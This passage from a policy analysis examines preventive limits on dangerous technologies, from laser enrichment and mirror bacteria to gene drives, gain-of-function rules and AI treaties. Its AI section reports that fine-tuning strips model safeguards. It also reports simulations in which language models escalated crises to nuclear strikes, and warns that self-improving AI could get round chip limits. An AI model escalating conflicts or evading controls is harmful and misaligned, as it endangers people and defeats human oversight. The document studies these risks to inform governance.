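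The company never built the North Carolina plant, mainly because demand for enrichment fell. Its successor, Global Laser Enrichment, completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied for a licence to build in Paducah, Kentucky, where it wants to recover usable uranium from the waste of an old enrichment plant. It did not have to include a proliferation assessment in the application, because the commission had turned down the physicists' petition. In January 2026 the US government awarded it $28 million for further development. No commercial laser enrichment plant is operating yet.

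## Halting or redirecting research in the life sciences

Unlike uranium, a living organism can reproduce and spread by itself. Biologists therefore have a strong reason to act before a dangerous capability exists, and several times they or their funders have done so. The limits they set address accidents as well as weapons. Most of these limits began with scientists or single governments, so they resemble preventive arms control but do not meet its definition.

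### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

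In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but researchers seem to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these terms into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over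 the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The pause in recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference did little harm because it was short and the scientists could reverse the rules as they learned more, much as Collingridge later advised. Critics object that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Laboratory safety was the problem that the participants could solve themselves, and solving it let them resume their research.

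Soviet scientists attended the meeting. At about the same time, their government was setting up Biopreparat, whose work on antibiotic resistance fell into the first category of experiments that Berg's group had asked everyone to defer. Containment rules restrain careless researchers but not a government that wants a dangerous organism. However, the Biological Weapons Convention already banned biological weapons, and a franker discussion in California would hardly have stopped a secret programme.

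### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

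Until recently, public funders treated building mirror cells as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned in the journal *Science* against creating them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape, so the immune system might not recognise bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked and could kill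 their host without any of the specialised traits that make ordinary bacteria dangerous.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but they could still use some nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

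The main uncertainty is how badly the immune system would fail. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that some of its defences do not depend on handedness. These could partly make up for the others if the defences work in parallel, but if they work in series, one failed step could disable the whole chain. Two rare inherited disorders that each knock out part of the immune system kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite treatment, and Cooper and Sweere argue that a mirror bacterium would probably evade more defences than either disorder removes. Both have a stake in the argument, since Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of it.

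Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient so that it would starve outside the laboratory, but this would not solve the problem because someone could later remove the dependence or repeat the work without it. Limiting uranium to low enrichment is a better barrier because enriching it further takes a large plant. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria while allowing most related research to continue.

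| Activity | Recommendation in the 2024 warning |
|---|---|
| Research that aims to create mirror bacteria | Do not permit or fund it |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it |
| Buying mirror components of DNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Making individual mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions |
| Building synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most of this work should continue |
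| Studying detection, immune responses and countermeasures | Consider open international programmes that make no mirror bacteria or key precursors |

### What official bodies have decided

A meeting in February 2025 to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. By that April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent the creation of mirror life, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington.

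International bodies have issued advice but no rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, a report by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, and proposes a global forum to define "red lines". The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity.

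Several funders in the United States have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The strongest official measure so far came in July 2026, when the US government used a footnote in a wider policy on dangerous research to bar federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

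The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe all oppose creating mirror bacteria. This is unusually broad agreement for a technology that does not exist. It contrasts mirror bacteria, which have no likely benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Rivals have little reason to race to create an organism that would threaten their own people and crops. Blinding lasers were easy to give up for a similar reason, since few commanders wanted them.

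The agreement has also faced no real test yet. The signatories of the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is trying to make mirror bacteria, and nobody could succeed soon. Some of them argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because once the technology was ready, it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it.

### The dispute over precursors

The hardest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins much faster than chemists can. Mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and often reacts to them only mildly. But a mirror ribosome would be a large step towards a mirror cell.

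The main objection to early limits comes from Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in Hangzhou has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of different components. Dozens of mirror molecules are already in development as drugs. Zhu compares a halt now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He would rather set a checkpoint at the point when someone first assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. He expects a mirror cell to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to make rules.

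The checkpoint works only if there is a long gap between the first ordinary cell built from synthetic parts and the first mirror cell. The gap would stay long if mirror parts remained as hard to make as they are today, but research like Zhu's is meant to make them easier to produce. Adamala and colleagues expect that once someone can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, the same method will work with mirror parts. The more mirror parts laboratories have by then, the less warning governments will get.

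The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the Washington workshop, shows wide disagreement among experts. One speaker suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, and another thought it premature to choose any measures for reducing risk. Several complained about missing evidence and imprecise terms. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025) describes a proposal by John H. Evans and four colleagues for a series of decision points instead of a ban. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the science adviser Gérard Escher, at a panel that year, preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework.

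A limit that covers only the creation of mirror bacteria is easy to justify. The sacrificed benefit *B* in the earlier formula for deciding when to act is close to zero, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. A limit imposed after the bacteria had escaped would also have almost no chance of success. For the mirror ribosome, *B* could be large, and the danger depends on how many difficult steps would remain between it and a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if its owners never put it into a cell. It would be hard to verify that they had kept to this condition.

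### Gene drives

Gene drives could bring much larger benefits than mirror bacteria, so researchers have mostly tried to make them safer rather than abandon them. An animal normally passes a gene carried on one of two matching chromosomes to about half its young. A gene drive copies itself onto the other chromosome, so nearly all the young inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms them. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes credits Kevin Esvelt, now at the MIT Media Lab and a signatory of the mirror life warning, with pioneering the use of CRISPR to build such drives in 2013. Researchers hope to use them to make malaria mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry the parasite. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children.

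A simple model shows how quickly an unrestricted drive could spread. Suppose the drive makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population, always copies itself and does its carriers no harm. A parent can pass on a copy without the drive only if both of its own copies lack it. If mating is random, the share without the drive is therefore squared in each generation, and after *n* generations it is

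0.99^(2^*n*)

The gene drive reaches about 47 per cent after six generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. Mosquitoes in a warm climate can complete nine generations within a year. A few escaped insects could in principle change a whole species, including in countries that never agreed to a release.

Self-limiting designs are meant to prevent this. In a split drive, the two parts needed for copying are in different places in the genome, and the animal passes one of them on normally. Esvelt and colleagues extended the idea to a "daisy chain", in which each part drives the next but nothing drives the first. Among descendants that always mate with wild partners, the chance of inheriting the first part halves each generation and falls below 1 per cent after seven. The second part then stops spreading, and later the third. A threshold drive spreads only where it is already common, so it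 would die out if a few carriers strayed into a neighbouring region.

Most of the evidence on gene drives comes from cage experiments and computer models. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London put an unrestricted drive into caged malaria mosquitoes, and the populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations. Split drives have also spread through caged mosquitoes, although some insects developed mutations that kept the drive from being copied. Nobody appears to have released a gene drive into the wild, so it is unknown how well the self-limiting designs would stay confined there.

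The closest field evidence comes from modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. In 2021 the British company Oxitec began releasing males in the Florida Keys with a gene that kills their female offspring. The gene disappeared from the wild population within two to three months, and researchers found no carriers more than 400 metres from the release sites. In Brazil, however, a few per cent of the offspring of an earlier Oxitec strain survived, and genes other than the self-limiting one entered the local population.

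In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity declined to adopt a moratorium on gene drives and called for case-by-case risk assessment and the consent of affected communities. National governments can still stop such work long before a gene drive is released. In August 2025 Burkina Faso shut down a malaria project that had recently released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. Because malaria kills so many people, a confined gene drive that regulators can test on a small scale seems better than a general halt, provided that the confinement works outdoors.

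### The American research pauses

The United States has twice paused "gain-of-function" research, which gives a disease agent new or stronger abilities. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to test vaccines, but the altered agent might escape, or the research might show others what to make. In 2011 two teams announced that they had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year.

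In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists to pause existing projects. The pause initially affected work to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed for testing treatments, but NIH later exempted several projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews, which only a handful of projects went through.

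President Trump ordered the second pause on 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect. According to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), the pause was to last until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy, which officials had 120 days to put in place. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

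The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. If such an outcome is possible but not likely, an independent panel must review the project before an agency can fund it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls into either category, and can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they violate the policy. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews, which they have until mid-January 2027 to do.

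Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a list of regulated agents with a judgement about consequences. Like the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, this can cover an organism that nobody has made yet. But a scientist who wants to test a vaccine by adapting a human virus to mice must decide whether the altered virus could cause serious harm, because the adaptation changes which species it can infect. With five years of funding at stake, many scientists may choose a different project to avoid the question.

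The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medicines and countermeasures. Both could be right, since a rule can permit a vaccine and still discourage the experiments that would have led to it. The MERS exemptions suggest that restrictions do hold back useful research, but that officials can reduce this loss by reviewing borderline projects quickly. The new panel is supposed to finish its reviews within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

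The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal funding. Others are "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law, according to the document. Purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening limits what researchers can buy without restricting the research itself. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each sequence with those of dangerous agents and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2006 a journalist showed why this might be necessary by having a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London home. Several leading suppliers agreed on common screening standards in 2009, and the United States issued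 voluntary guidance the following year.

Screening DNA orders at the supplier is an attractive way to limit research because a few suppliers serve many laboratories, and most customers would hardly notice the check. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components for the same reason. But a voluntary system puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the screening and may lose impatient customers to competitors that don't screen. Anyone with something to hide may go to those competitors too. Screening also works best against known dangers, since a company can recognise a harmful sequence only if someone has already linked it to harm.

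American law still does not require every gene synthesis supplier to screen orders. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did, but the May 2025 order told the White House science office to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill would apply to every company selling to American customers and would have their screening systems tested through attempts to deceive them. The bill went to a Senate committee, and AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization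 and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no further action.

In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that they feared AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. Of all the limits on biology discussed here, mandatory screening probably offers the most protection relative to the benefits lost, and its supporters include companies that would normally resist regulation.

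### Warnings that advertise the danger

A public warning about dangerous research may give someone the idea of pursuing it. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying that such weapons were easy to make. The scientists who warned about mirror life published a 299-page technical report alongside their article, and newspapers around the world covered their warning.

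Secrecy would also have had drawbacks. Scientists had discussed the dangers of mirror organisms in print as early as 1992, and public funders were openly paying for work towards creating such organisms. Without a public explanation, researchers who saw mirror bacteria only as a fascinating goal would probably have continued, and outside experts could not have checked the analysis for mistakes. Publishing it gave would-be attackers little of immediate use, since even the best laboratories are probably at least a decade from making mirror bacteria.

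A public warning is riskier when only a few easy steps remain, because it helps an attacker at once and leaves governments little time to respond. A scientist would then do better to tell a government or the affected suppliers privately and publish the details later, if at all. DNA companies already keep parts of their screening methods confidential for this reason.

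## Early limits on artificial intelligence

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, plan operations and steer drones, so it is too late to limit AI as a whole before its introduction. An early limit has to cover something AI cannot yet do, or a use that armed forces have not yet adopted.

Limiting an AI model is harder than limiting a missile, because developers do not design most of the model's abilities one by one. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model handles a huge collection of examples well. Developers often discover what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Most proposals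 therefore restrict the data, chips and research used to build a model. Others forbid particular military uses.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training examples so that the model never learns it. This is a design-based limit, like using low-enriched fuel in a research reactor. Such a limit matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers and cut them off, but a developer cannot recall published weights or stop anyone from training them further (fine-tuning).

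Older safeguards mostly taught a finished model to suppress dangerous answers, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undid them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material before training would last longer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them left out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. A milder version used a small AI classifier to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

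The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times what the older safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles weakened an older safeguard, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

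The method removes knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model still answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good data to be the greater obstacle, because the research collection they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. Their models were small, and they measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions.

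The Arc Institute in California and its partners took a similar approach with Evo 2, a biology model released in 2025 that can propose new DNA sequences. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but withheld the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model handled such viruses poorly. Withholding data is a weaker barrier when the same data are available elsewhere, and other researchers later found that further training could restore part of the missing ability.

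The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
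|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code, finding mistakes and using software tools. A model that improves at programming will probably improve at hacking even if it sees no examples of attacks. Facts about a pathogen are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, and does little against general tendencies such as abusive language. Another, simpler explanation is that cuts to the added training could not remove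 what K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing a model that would extend what freely available models can do, and the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to just below it. If every developer followed this rule, the hacking ability of open models would stop rising, but a single developer that ignored it would raise the limit for all the others.

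The effect of removing dangerous training data seems to last longest where the knowledge is specialised and hard to collect again. Even there, the removal is easier to reverse than low enrichment of uranium. It probably hinders amateurs more than governments, since a state that wants a military model can train one on whatever data it likes.

### Limits on chips

Chips are easier to track than data. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. A government that knows where the chips are and who uses them has some idea of who could build a powerful model.

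A location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore, so it could not pass for a chip located there unless someone had extracted its key.

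In 2025 American senators proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks are ready, partly because an owner could refuse to update the chip's built-in software. They would have inspectors find the chips first. Location checks also do not show what a chip is computing.

Licensing is the more established tool. The United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in data centres elsewhere, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other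 countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement, but the exporter must report the sale.

That exemption illustrates the main objection to export rules, that they are one-sided. The rule depends on who owns the computing, not on how it is used. An American company may train a model in Malaysia that a Chinese company in the building next door would need a licence to train. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presents the rule as protecting national security while promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology.

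China also proposed export rules in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Reuters. The rules would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. Neither government's policy is preventive arms control, because each would deny the other a capability that its own developers remain free to pursue.

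American export rules may still delay China, and they produce records of where chips go, which inspectors could use if the two countries ever reached an agreement. But the rules also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, whose output American licences would not cover. More manufacturers would make the chips harder to count. The rules would fit better into arms control if the United States accepted equivalent checks on its own data centres.

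### Agreements to stop before a capability exists

Some writers want governments to agree on a limit for AI before anyone reaches it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote a much more detailed draft. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely, which they expect could take decades.

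The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
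| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site | Forbidden |
| Research towards more capable general models | Forbidden |
| Using current models, and building specialised ones such as self-driving systems | Allowed within the other limits |

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed, or about four at a more realistic half speed, to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²², the level that requires monitoring, in a week or two, so a developer with a hidden cluster of the permitted size could evade monitoring fairly easily.

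Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They still propose it because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. The estimate they use is that the computation required falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. At a sixfold yearly reduction, this would take about two and a half years. They think inspectors could monitor a research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

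The MIRI draft cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. But the protocol lets states develop and build the lasers, whereas the draft would stop work that "materially advances" towards superintelligence, for fear that someone could create it by accident. The draft also requires far more verification. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to them. The United States and China would form the initial governing council, and each would have a veto.

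The proposal depends on timing because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its creation. They would also have to control the use of a model that can do much of AI research itself, since it could find ways around limits on chips. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) warns that AI may be close to a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. If the warning is right, a treaty that covers only training and research may soon be too late.

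Britain's own proposal is much looser. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
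- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these forbids or caps a capability. The first could still become a strict limit if governments required proof that safety methods would work before a developer trained a more powerful model. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Developers could not meet such a requirement today, so it would in effect halt the training of more powerful models. Requiring only a reasonable effort might change little. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

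Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The Manchester Compact might serve as such a first step, though Burnham has not presented it as a step towards a halt.

### Military AI and the researchers who build it

Two papers recommend that AI researchers help design limits on military AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) blame bad definitions for part of the slow progress toward such limits. One influential definition covers only weapons that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes nearly everything armies use. An American definition is so broad that critics say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

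Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose special oversight for any system that both depends on modern AI methods with risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain and uses AI to help decide or advise on the use of lethal force. This test applies whether or not a person approves each attack, so it covers planning software that recommends targets, which might be left out of the talks on autonomous weapons. It would also cover a great many systems, so it works better as a trigger for testing than as the basis for a ban.

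They would ban AI only from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human supervision, and from giving orders to human soldiers as an "AI general". They object that such systems make confident mistakes and that people trust them too readily. For all other uses, they prefer a voluntary international body that keeps updating its testing standards, much as engineers revise the rules of the internet. Each government would test its own weapons, which would protect secrets but require rivals to trust the results.

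The ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons has the best prospects. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. This is probably the closest the United States and China have come to preventive arms control for AI. It was a political statement without verification, and it did not settle how far AI may advise the person who decides. But the promise is easy to keep because neither government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

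*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concentrates on verification. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model would escalate a crisis. In simulations the paper cites, researchers had language models play national leaders, and all five models in one experiment showed some escalation. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. These were games with older models, so they are weak evidence of how a current military system would behave, but they do show why a rival might want some assurance.

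Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing used for military AI without restricting civilian AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in civilian ones, and want researchers to test this. Even if they are right, an army could adapt a model that a company had trained for civilian customers, and Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between AI companies and arms manufacturers. A limit on military computing would therefore have to include the computing used to train civilian models, which would bring back the restrictions on civilian AI that they hope to avoid.

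Fujimoto and Benz's more promising idea is that each country has reason to want its rivals to keep humans in charge. A commander who fears a false alarm on the other side is safer if a person there can question the computer. Scientists helped American and Soviet officials recognise a common interest in limiting missile defences, and Fujimoto and Benz hope that AI researchers can do the same. The comparison is imperfect because many leading AI researchers work for companies that are racing to build the technology.

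### The case against early limits

Critics of early limits can argue that it is hard to define what to ban. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The chemical and biological conventions define banned substances by their intended purpose. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would infer the purpose largely from the size of the project, which would catch some harmless large models and miss any small dangerous ones. Hacking ability is also hard to define because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the owner repair it, and Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software.

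Software is also easy to copy. Kimi K3's nearly 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they count missiles. Fujimoto and Benz see the long failure to agree on inspections for biological weapons as a warning, and expect military AI to be harder still. This is a strong objection to limits on existing models. It is weaker against limits on training, because chips cannot be copied like files, and it gives governments a reason to act before a model is trained.

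AI also develops faster than governments negotiate. The hacking score of Moonshot's models more than doubled from one release to the next, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over twelve years. A treaty with fixed thresholds could be out of date before it took effect. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds, but the United States and China would both have to consent.

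Delay also forfeits benefits, and how much is lost varies greatly between the proposals. Filtering out text about biological threats takes under 1 per cent of the training effort and has not reduced general ability in tests so far. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches gives up almost nothing useful. A halt lasting decades could give up new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse as further drawbacks. They still consider the halt worthwhile because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent.

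Under the earlier formula for deciding when to act, a harm as large as extinction can outweigh almost any benefit. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, or who thinks that China or the United States would cheat, can use the same formula and decide to wait. Müller's objection is especially strong here because neither government knows what it would give up. A country that stopped alone would gain little safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began.
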